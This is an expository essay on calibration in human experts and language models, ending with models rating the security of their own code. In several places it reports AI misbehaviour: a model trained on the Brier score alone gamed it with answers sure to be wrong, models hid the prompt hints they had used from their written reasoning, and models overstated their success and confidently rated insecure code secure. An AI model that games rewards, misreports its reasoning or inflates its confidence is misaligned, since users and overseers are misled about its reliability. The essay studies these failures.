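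Lichtenstein and colleagues also judged weather forecasters to be quite well calibrated, unlike most other people researchers had tested. When people estimated a number, such as a country's population, by giving a range that should have contained it 98% of the time, the true number fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time. Some data suggested that forecasters did not make this mistake. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the forecasters' training, experience or special instructions, or from the quantities they estimated, such as tomorrow's high temperature.

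### Feedback on the answer and on the number

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offer an explanation in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied professionals whose quick decisions worked, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. They had expected to disagree about expert judgement, but they agreed that intuitive skill develops only under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to the outcome, and people must have enough practice to learn those cues, with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

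Nurses in newborn intensive care units can meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified their cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock-pickers can practise for just as long, but if public information contained a reliable sign that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it.

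Forecasting rain at an official gauge meets both conditions too. Kahneman and Klein also count medicine as a field with fairly regular cues, so physicians' miscalibration probably has more to do with feedback. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* that a misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die, and the physician may never learn of the error. Developers also get little feedback about the security of their code.

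Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected the patients he suspected. Each new case would have made him more confident in a skill he did not have.

The two conditions can also hold for one part of a job and fail for another, producing what Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters are better at predicting routine temperature and rain than hail, and auditors may be better at judging unpaid bills than signs of fraud. Professionals may not notice when they leave the area they have mastered, because people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality. Klein is somewhat more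 favourable to experts. The weather forecasters and engineers he studied usually resisted requests for judgements outside their field, perhaps because errors had direct consequences for them.

Kahneman and Klein were mainly explaining accuracy. Good calibration also requires feedback on stated confidence. A physician could become excellent at recognising pneumonia without learning how often diagnoses rated 8 out of 10 for confidence are right. Forecasters got feedback on both their forecasts and their confidence, because they regularly stated probabilities on the same scale and soon saw what the weather did.

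A training experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff supports this distinction. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well their probabilities matched their results. Their average overconfidence gap fell from 0.063 to 0.020, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, even when people used the same probability scale. They had apparently learned to adjust their numbers for one kind of question without becoming better judges of their own knowledge in general.

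Even clear feedback may not weaken a strong impression. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Because the cues he relied on were so weak, a well-calibrated assessor would have given nearly every candidate the same probability of success.

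### The hard-easy effect

Comparing forecasters with physicians is not entirely fair, because overconfidence depends partly on how difficult the task is. On two-choice general-knowledge questions, people tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they get more right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported this pattern in 1977, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect.

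The hard-easy effect occurs because confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. Suppose someone gets 90% of an easy quiz right with an average confidence of 0.82, and 60% of a hard quiz right with an average confidence of 0.72. Subtracting accuracy from confidence gives an overconfidence gap of −0.08 on the easy quiz and 0.12 on the hard one. A researcher who gave only one of the quizzes would therefore call this person underconfident if it was the easy quiz and overconfident if it was the hard one.

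The rating scale produces part of the effect. When a question has two possible answers, people usually rate their confidence in their chosen answer from 0.5 to 1, since a pure guess has a 50% chance of being right. On this scale, people can't be overconfident if they get every question right, or underconfident if they get fewer than half right.

The internists' ratings also changed far less than their accuracy. They appeared overconfident even on the easier cases, but those were still hard, since the internists got 45% of them wrong. Rain in St. Louis was easier to predict. A forecaster who always predicted a dry period would have been right at an average point about 77% of the time. Given the hard-easy effect, we would expect slight underconfidence on a task like that, and Winkler and Murphy found it.

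Some of the forecasters' advantage may therefore come from the difficulty of the task. Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it, because the area forecasts were consistently too low, a pattern the hard-easy effect doesn't produce. Still, the size of an overconfidence gap is hard to interpret without the success rate. A fairer comparison of the two professions would give physicians routine cases from their own practice and ask them for probabilities.

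### Whether experts know what they don't know

Physicians can be overconfident on average and still sense which cases need more care. Fraundorf and colleagues write that some researchers see overconfidence as the main danger, while others argue that physicians rarely need to estimate their overall accuracy but constantly need to notice when to slow down or consult someone. Reviews of the medical literature have found that physicians' self-assessments predict their performance weakly to moderately.

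Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested whether experts judge the accuracy of their own answers better than nonexperts do. Both groups answered questions on climate science, psychological statistics or investment and rated their confidence in each answer. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as the nonexperts were.

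The John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, explains that experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right. Suppose an expert answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and rates every answer 0.85, while a nonexpert answers 50 correctly and rates every answer 0.70. The expert's confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.05, and the nonexpert's by 0.20. But because each gives every answer the same rating, neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the expert is more confident than the nonexpert when wrong.

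Experts' and nonexperts' confidence in wrong answers is hard to compare because the two groups get different questions wrong. Experts' errors are more likely to come from questions that are misleading even to people who know the subject. Han and Dunning also found that experts scored about as low as nonexperts on resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Resolution is calculated from all the answers, but it can't exceed a(1 − a), where a is the share of correct answers, so its maximum is 0.25 for someone who gets half the questions right and 0.16 for someone who gets 80% right. Experts could therefore be somewhat better at sorting their answers than the similar scores suggest, but the evidence that they recognise their own errors is still weak.

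Expertise looks more useful in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), which examines how often people claim to know terms that do not exist. Across 17 studies, people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of its invented terms. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology further supported this finding, as did experiments that varied people's expertise. People who merely considered themselves experts were more likely to make false claims. Real knowledge helped most among people who rated their own expertise highly, although Atir and colleagues describe the protection as modest.

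These results are compatible with Han and Dunning's because recognizing a disease's name is a different task from diagnosing it. A physician who knows most disease names may notice at once that an invented one is unfamiliar. A wrong diagnosis gives no such signal, since it comes from the same knowledge that usually produces right ones. In line with this, Atir and colleagues found that more knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew a term. People who knew less were more likely to deliberate, and may have wrongly convinced themselves that a term was familiar.

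Someone's belief that they are an expert is therefore poor evidence that they know their limits. Tested knowledge is better evidence, but it does not guarantee that an expert's confidence will fall when an answer is wrong.

The Dunning-Kruger effect, named after a 1999 article by David Dunning and Justin Kruger, is the claim that the poorest performers in a field are also the worst at judging their own performance. Critics argue that much of this pattern can be a statistical artifact. If everyone guessed that they ranked above 60% of their peers, people in the bottom quarter would overestimate their rank by about 48 percentage points on average, and people in the top quarter would underestimate theirs by about 28. The weakest performers would look least self-aware even though everyone had made the same guess. Even if the critics are wrong, the effect compares weak performers with strong ones,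 so it does not show whether competent physicians are less confident in the cases they get wrong.

### Reasons against one's own answer

People can sometimes improve their calibration without feedback. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people become overconfident because they look mainly for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen. To test this, they asked volunteers recruited through a student newspaper advertisement to answer general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

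In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. Before answering another ten, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option. Average confidence dropped from 72.0% to 69.7%, while the share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so the overconfidence gap fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Almost two thirds of that improvement came from better answers, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant by itself.

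A second experiment tested which reasons mattered. People chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and then stated their confidence. The table compares each group's gap on those questions with its gap on ordinary ones.

| Reasons they wrote | Gap on ordinary questions | Gap with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for their answer | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| One against their answer | 0.074 | 0.052 |
| One for and one against | 0.067 | 0.057 |

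None of these changes in the gap was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues based their conclusion on the calibration error within the Brier score. This error fell significantly only in the group that wrote a reason against their answer, from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, probably because people think of such reasons unprompted. When people wrote one reason of each kind, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one.

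Finding a real objection was also difficult. Of the 66 people asked for opposing reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 people out of the main analysis, but the improvement remained significant when they were included.

It is less clear that the exercise helped people identify which answers were wrong. In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose with the total strength of the reasons they had listed for it (a correlation of 0.56), but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it (0.00). Resolution improved from 0.009 to 0.018, but this could have been chance. It seems that listing objections made people less confident overall, but that they still based their confidence in each answer on the reasons for it.

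Klein's "premortem" applies a similar idea to groups. A team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend this partly because members of an organisation tend to stop voicing doubts once it has committed to a plan. Researchers have also tried asking AI models to look for faults in their own work.

The instructions clinicians receive seem to affect their accuracy and confidence. Aiyer and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians who explicitly considered alternative diagnoses became more accurate and better calibrated. Asking clinicians to reflect on their decision without guidance improved neither accuracy nor calibration. In another study, prompting clinicians to consider "red flags", warning signs of a serious illness, made them more confident on simpler cases but no more accurate.

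## How a language model comes to state a confidence

A language model writes text, including any confidence it states, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can read a confidence from the probabilities, ask the model to write one, or run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. These three methods often give different results.

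### The probabilities of its words

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The model continues the text "Answer:" with A, B, C or D, and if it gives D a probability of 0.8, researchers take 0.8 as its confidence in D. For a longer answer, they multiply the probabilities of all the tokens. Long answers get low values even if every token was likely, since twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the token probabilities instead.

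According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models write "true" or "false" about an answer and used the probability of the word as the confidence. This early work found good calibration on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

A token's probability measures how likely the word is to come next in a particular text, not how likely the statement is to be true. As an estimate of the latter, it can be too low, because a model may divide its probability among several ways of phrasing the same fact. It can also be far too high, especially in models that write out their reasoning first. Once the reasoning has reached "1931", the model is almost certain to give "1931" as its answer, however weak the reasoning was. In a test by Damani and colleagues, such a model answered 63.0% of questions correctly. The average probability of its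 answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36, about what it would be if nearly all the probabilities were close to 1. The small differences between them still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.72.

High word probability is even weaker evidence that code is safe. If much of the code a model learned from loads YAML files with the parser's default setting, the model will give that setting a high probability even if it is unsafe. Kimi-K3 used this setting in the file-import service that failed every security test. A dangerous setting may also be only a few tokens in a program of several thousand, so its probability barely affects the average.

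### A number the model writes

Most commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so users have to ask the model how confident it is. Typically the model answers the question, then is shown the question and its answer again and asked for a percentage or a category such as "almost certain". The model generates this reply like any other text. It writes "90%" because those tokens were likely to come next, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the number matches how often the model is right.

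*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. When the model chose its confidence from a list of categories, its ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC was 0.71. When it wrote a digit from 0 to 9, on a different set of questions, its ECE was 0.17 and its AUROC was 0.68. Its average word probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than either form of stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.75.

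### Agreement among repeated answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A single date might have looked like knowledge, but the disagreement among the three showed that the model was guessing. Researchers can calculate a confidence by asking a model the same question many times and finding the share of its answers that match the most common one. For longer answers, they first have to decide which ones mean the same thing.

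Agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it always answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. One of these answers must have come up at least five times, so the method would have assigned a confidence of at least 50% to a wrong answer. Models process tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard in every run. Similarly, a model can write a program several times and include the same vulnerability each time.

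*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, measured how much a simple agreement check helps. Four frontier models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores.

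| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after check | Wrong, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell.

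### Why guessing pays

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because rescaling probabilities that are consistently too high or too low improves the model's predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

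The scoring rule therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

Expected score for answering = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a chance of 1 in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers simply as right or wrong, and developers use such scores to choose between models.

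On the same 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model how many. For a chosen threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Then

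Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is also positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

p − pt − t + pt > 0

p > t

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The 2026 version corrects it to 3.

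Stating the rule changed how some models behaved. When the instructions made clear that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. But the four frontier models in the table did not adjust enough when penalties were equivalent to 3 or 9 points. Without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at those penalties, so they would have done better by never answering.

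Developers can also build such penalties into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty teaches a fixed threshold, whereas users need different thresholds for a pub quiz and a drug dose. That paper introduces a training method with an adjustable target. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in their requests, which limits the approach in practice.

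### Training on the Brier score

Penalties of this kind teach a model when to answer, but not which number to state. The Brier score can do that. Let p be the true chance that an answer is right and q the confidence the model states. If the reward is the negative of the squared error, then

Expected reward R(q) = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Differentiating with respect to q gives

R′(q) = 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q)

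This is zero only at q = p. The second derivative is −2, so the model's average score is highest when it states the true probability that its answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 scores −0.21 on average, while stating 0.95 scores about −0.27.

When the Brier score is the only reward, however, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. This happened in one experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a model trained on the Brier score alone ended with an ECE of about 0.05 and an accuracy of zero.

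Damani and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a point for a right answer. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

A model that states its true probability p then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score also rewards true probabilities, but its penalties have no limit, and it can favor a wrong answer. Combined with one point for correctness, it would give an expected reward of about −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and 0 for a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

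To test the combined reward, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Reward in training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE | AUROC |
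|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration on the trained task became excellent, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, calibration error was half that of ordinary training, but 0.21 is still large, as Damani and colleagues say. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Its discrimination carried over almost completely to unfamiliar tasks, which is perhaps more useful, since poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. The 12 people whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained with feedback didn't improve on questions with different content, so the model seems to have learned something more general than they did, although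 the two experiments are too different to compare closely.

Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than training it on the combined reward. The prompt lowered ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.46 to 0.39 for the model rewarded only for right answers. The model trained on the combined reward had an ECE of 0.26 without the prompt.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that web search made models severely overconfident, which they attribute to unreliable material in the results, while running code reduced miscalibration by giving the models definite feedback. They then trained tool-using models with a reward for both accuracy and calibration, and report that the gains carried over to noisy web searches and to mathematics.

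### Whether the number reflects an internal state

A model could produce a plausible confidence in at least two ways. It might form an internal estimate while answering and then report it. Or it might use only the finished answer, as an outsider would have to, and infer that answers of this kind are usually right.

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for an internal estimate in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token. They focused on the line break just after the answer. The request for a confidence came later in the text, and a model can't use text it hasn't reached, so the request couldn't have affected anything stored at the line break.

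The researchers could change the stated confidence by altering the model's activations at the line break. Adding a pattern typical of high confidence raised it, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. In another test, they copied the activations at the line break from a question where the model had low confidence into one where it had high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Blocking the final step's access to the question and answer had no more effect than a control, which suggests that the model retrieved an estimate it had already made.

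This estimate reflected more than the word probabilities. Several measures of word probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. Two other open models gave similar results, though Kumaran and colleagues allow that other mechanisms may contribute.

In March 2026, some of the same researchers also reported that internal confidence affects what models do (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*). They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions with no way to abstain, and it got 63.7% right. They computed its confidence from its word probabilities, which were extreme enough to need a large correction. With two options, the correction would lower 99% to 75%.

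They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models they analysed, even after they accounted for word probabilities. Stated confidence and word probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at predicting whether an answer was right.

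Researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B to test whether its confidence affects whether it abstains. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they tried, and on 7.0% when they raised it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with lowered confidence and 53.7% with raised confidence. The difference is 5.5 percentage points, so the confidence signal that controlled whether the model answered was only loosely related to whether its answers were correct.

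Models also followed explicit thresholds poorly. GPT-4o was told to answer only if its confidence was above 46%, yet it abstained about half the time when its confidence was 80%. Gemma rarely abstained under the same wording, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore does not guarantee that the model will apply a 90% threshold.

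None of this proves that models know themselves better than others could. Philosophers call such an advantage privileged access. For example, you can feel your own hunger, while other people have to infer it from your behaviour. A model may have an internal estimate of whether an answer fits a question, but another model might be able to work out the same thing from the same text.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. In its favour, Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. Song and colleagues found evidence against it when they tested whether models could report their "temperature", a setting that controls how random their word choices are. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the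 text rather than the actual setting, and a different model shown the same text did equally well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model may be better than others at explaining its own activations simply because it already works in their format, while another model needs them translated.

An accurate report is therefore not enough to establish introspection, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also argues. Stronger experiments change the model's hidden activations but not the visible text. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), such changes altered the models' reports, so the reports depended on something internal. The line-break experiments also changed activations while leaving the text alone. But a stated confidence can depend on an internal estimate and still be wrong, because the estimate may be poor.

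People, like language models, can be wrong about why they made a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. When researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

### Estimating a score afterwards

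Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that compared people with four chatbots (versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku). Both groups predicted how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions, forecasting American football games and identifying hand-drawn sketches, then estimated their scores after finishing. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. People typically moved their estimates closer to their real scores afterwards, but the chatbots did not and, if anything, became more overconfident.

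Gemini did worst on the sketches. It predicted it would identify 10.03 out of 20 correctly, identified 0.93 on average, and afterwards estimated it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did.

These results need not conflict with the evidence for an internal estimate, because the tasks differ. Gemma rated each answer immediately, whereas the chatbots estimated a total over many answers, which requires combining any uncertainty about individual answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues showed that people's confidence in single answers also differs from their estimates of a total. The chatbot data span two years of model updates, so the overconfidence was not limited to one version, but the scores may no longer describe current models.

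### How models differ from human experts

Wherever someone can check the answers, a model's record of confidence and results can be far larger than any individual expert's. It is easy, and often cheap, to ask a model the same question a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a physician diagnosing a patient. In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues put thousands of questions to four models under several scoring rules, at a cost of $2,779. The internists in Meyer and colleagues' study diagnosed four cases each.

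A model can also learn from each of those results, while physicians and developers often never discover their mistakes. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, suggested that chatbots might become better at judging themselves after thousands or millions of trials. Results from Brier-score training support this, at least for tasks similar to those in training.

But training on results can also make a model sound surer than it should. Rewarding Qwen only for right answers raised its accuracy on the trained task by 23 percentage points, and its stated confidence then gave no indication of which answers were right. On unfamiliar tasks, its calibration was worse than before training. A user would have trouble noticing this in conversation because, as Oppenheimer points out, people read doubt in a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and a chatbot provides fewer such cues.

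A second opinion is less useful when it comes from another copy of the same model. If two physicians each misdiagnose 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 4%. Two copies of a model have the same training and the same gaps in knowledge, so their errors are not independent. About a third of GPT-5's wrong answers passed the agreement check, in which the same model answered again and judged whether its answers were consistent. Unlike a physician's blind spot, which affects that physician's patients, a model's blind spot can appear wherever people use the model, with the same high confidence each time.

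## Models judging the security of code they have written

Mousavi's team asked 44 professional developers whether they had solved a task securely, and the developers answered with a level of agreement. Siddiq and colleagues asked three language models much the same question about code the models had just written. The models gave a probability for each of 36,000 programs, so their confidence can be compared directly with results.

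GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote 20 programs for each of 100 short Python tasks at each of six temperature settings. Each task was designed to make a particular kind of vulnerability likely. In separate requests, each model then estimated the probability that its program worked and the probability that it was secure. Siddiq and colleagues ran every program and counted it as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood an attack.

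| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure programs | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Insecure but rated 0.8 or more, share of all programs | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| Insecure share of programs rated 0.8 or more | at least 71% | at least 51% | at least 86% |

The last line assumes that every secure program got a high rating, so the true shares are probably higher. Someone who accepted only the highly rated programs from Qwen3-Coder-Next would have accepted at least six insecure programs for every secure one.

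Temperature made little difference to the ratings or the results. Across all settings, 5.4% to 17.3% of programs were secure. If each model had always given its overall success rate as its confidence, the Brier scores would have been about 0.12, 0.14 and 0.06, far better than the actual ones. Siddiq and colleagues did not report AUROC or any other measure of discrimination, so it is unclear how well the ratings distinguished secure programs from insecure ones.

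The ECE, Brier scores and high-confidence failure rates above come from the table in which Siddiq and colleagues give confidence intervals. Two of their other tables, which compare security with functionality and small tasks with whole repositories, show much smaller errors for the same 100 tasks. In those tables, the three models' ECEs are 0.41, 0.16 and 0.24, and their high-confidence failure rates are 16.9%, 9.6% and 9.0%. Siddiq and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The secure rates are the same in all three tables, so the programs were probably the same and the ratings different. All three models are overconfident in both sets of results, but the size of the overconfidence is much less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. The high-confidence failure rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, is 38.3% in the first table and 9.0% in the other two.

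### A question that assumed the code worked

The models look more overconfident than they were, because the security question assumed that their code worked, but code that didn't work counted as insecure. The effect is largest for models whose code rarely works.

Only 14.0% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's programs worked, and 44% of those were secure, so about 6% of all its programs were both working and secure. If the model's average confidence had matched the 44% security rate of its working programs, scoring it against the 6% would still have produced an overconfidence gap of 0.38, almost as large as the measured gap of about 0.40. The same mismatch could account for 0.25 of GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.46 and 0.14 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's gap of 0.24.

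Siddiq and colleagues also calculated the ECE for working programs alone. For these programs, the question and the verdict match.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked | 36% | 54% | 14% |
| Secure share of working programs | 39% | 31% | 44% |
| ECE, all programs | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| ECE, working programs only | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Between 61% and 69% of the calibration error remains, so the models were poorly calibrated even on a fair reading of the question. But the remaining error may not all be overconfidence, because ECE doesn't show whether ratings were too high or too low. Qwen3-Coder-Next's average rating across all its programs was about 0.47, close to the 44% of its working programs that were secure. If its average rating for working programs was also about 0.47, an ECE of 0.29 means that it rated some groups of programs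 far too high and others far too low. GPT-4o-mini's average rating was about 0.60, while 39% of its working programs were secure, which looks more like ordinary overconfidence.

The ratings of whether the code worked are cleaner evidence, because that question was worded without assumptions. All three models gave an average probability above 0.9 that their code worked, while 36%, 54% and 14% of their programs did. The models judged security better than functionality in both versions of the security figures. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that this is because an unsafe function call is visible in the code, whereas a program may fail for reasons the model can't see, such as a missing library or an unexpected output format. But some of the programs counted as insecure may have failed only because of a formatting detail, with no flaw that an attacker could use.

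### Other ways of getting a number

Siddiq and colleagues tried three alternatives to asking for a rating. Token probabilities did worst, with an expected calibration error of about 0.80 for both models that provided them. The average probability was about 0.95, but roughly 15% of the programs were secure. This gap is expected because token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, not whether the code is secure.

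What they call sampling-based consistency had an ECE of almost zero only because they calculated that confidence from the security test results themselves.

In the third alternative, the model listed possible vulnerabilities before giving its rating. At a temperature of 0, this made GPT-4o-mini's ratings worse, with an ECE of 0.55. At a temperature of 0.8, the ECE was 0.09, and only 1.0% of programs were insecure but rated 0.8 or more. The improvement seems to have come from lower ratings overall, which suited tasks the model usually failed. Listing vulnerabilities apparently did not help the model identify the exceptions. At a temperature of 1, its Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 it would have scored with a constant rating equal to its success rate of 12.2%.

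### Fixing known flaws in whole repositories

The models appeared much more overconfident when they worked on real software projects. Siddiq and colleagues gave them 125 tasks in C, Java, PHP and Python. In each task, the model had to patch a known vulnerability, given a description of it and parts of the repository. The high-confidence failure rates were 83.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 70.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 73.9% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

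These figures are shares of all patches. Of GPT-4o-mini's patches, 83.6% failed, and 83.2% both failed and received a high rating from the model, so it rated almost every failed patch highly. Its success rate was 16.4%, slightly higher than on the small tasks, but its average confidence rose from about 0.60 to 0.86. The other two models' confidence also rose sharply, while their success rates changed by about five percentage points or less.

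Siddiq and colleagues attribute much of the deterioration to the complexity of code spread over many files, but the kind of task may matter as much. On the small tasks, the models wrote new code from instructions that didn't warn them about a flaw. In the repositories, they knew which flaw to fix and had just tried to fix it, which could easily make a high rating seem appropriate. The comparison also uses the lower of the two sets of figures for the small tasks. With that set, GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence failure rate rises from 16.9% to 83.2%. With the higher set, it rises from 33.9%.

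Some of the error comes from patches that left the project unable to build, which counted as insecure whatever they contained. Among patches that did build, the ECE was 0.50, 0.52 and 0.52. Compared with the small tasks, that is an increase of only 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini, but 0.27 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.10 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. (This breakdown starts from overall repository figures that don't match the averages reported elsewhere in the study, so it is only a rough guide.)

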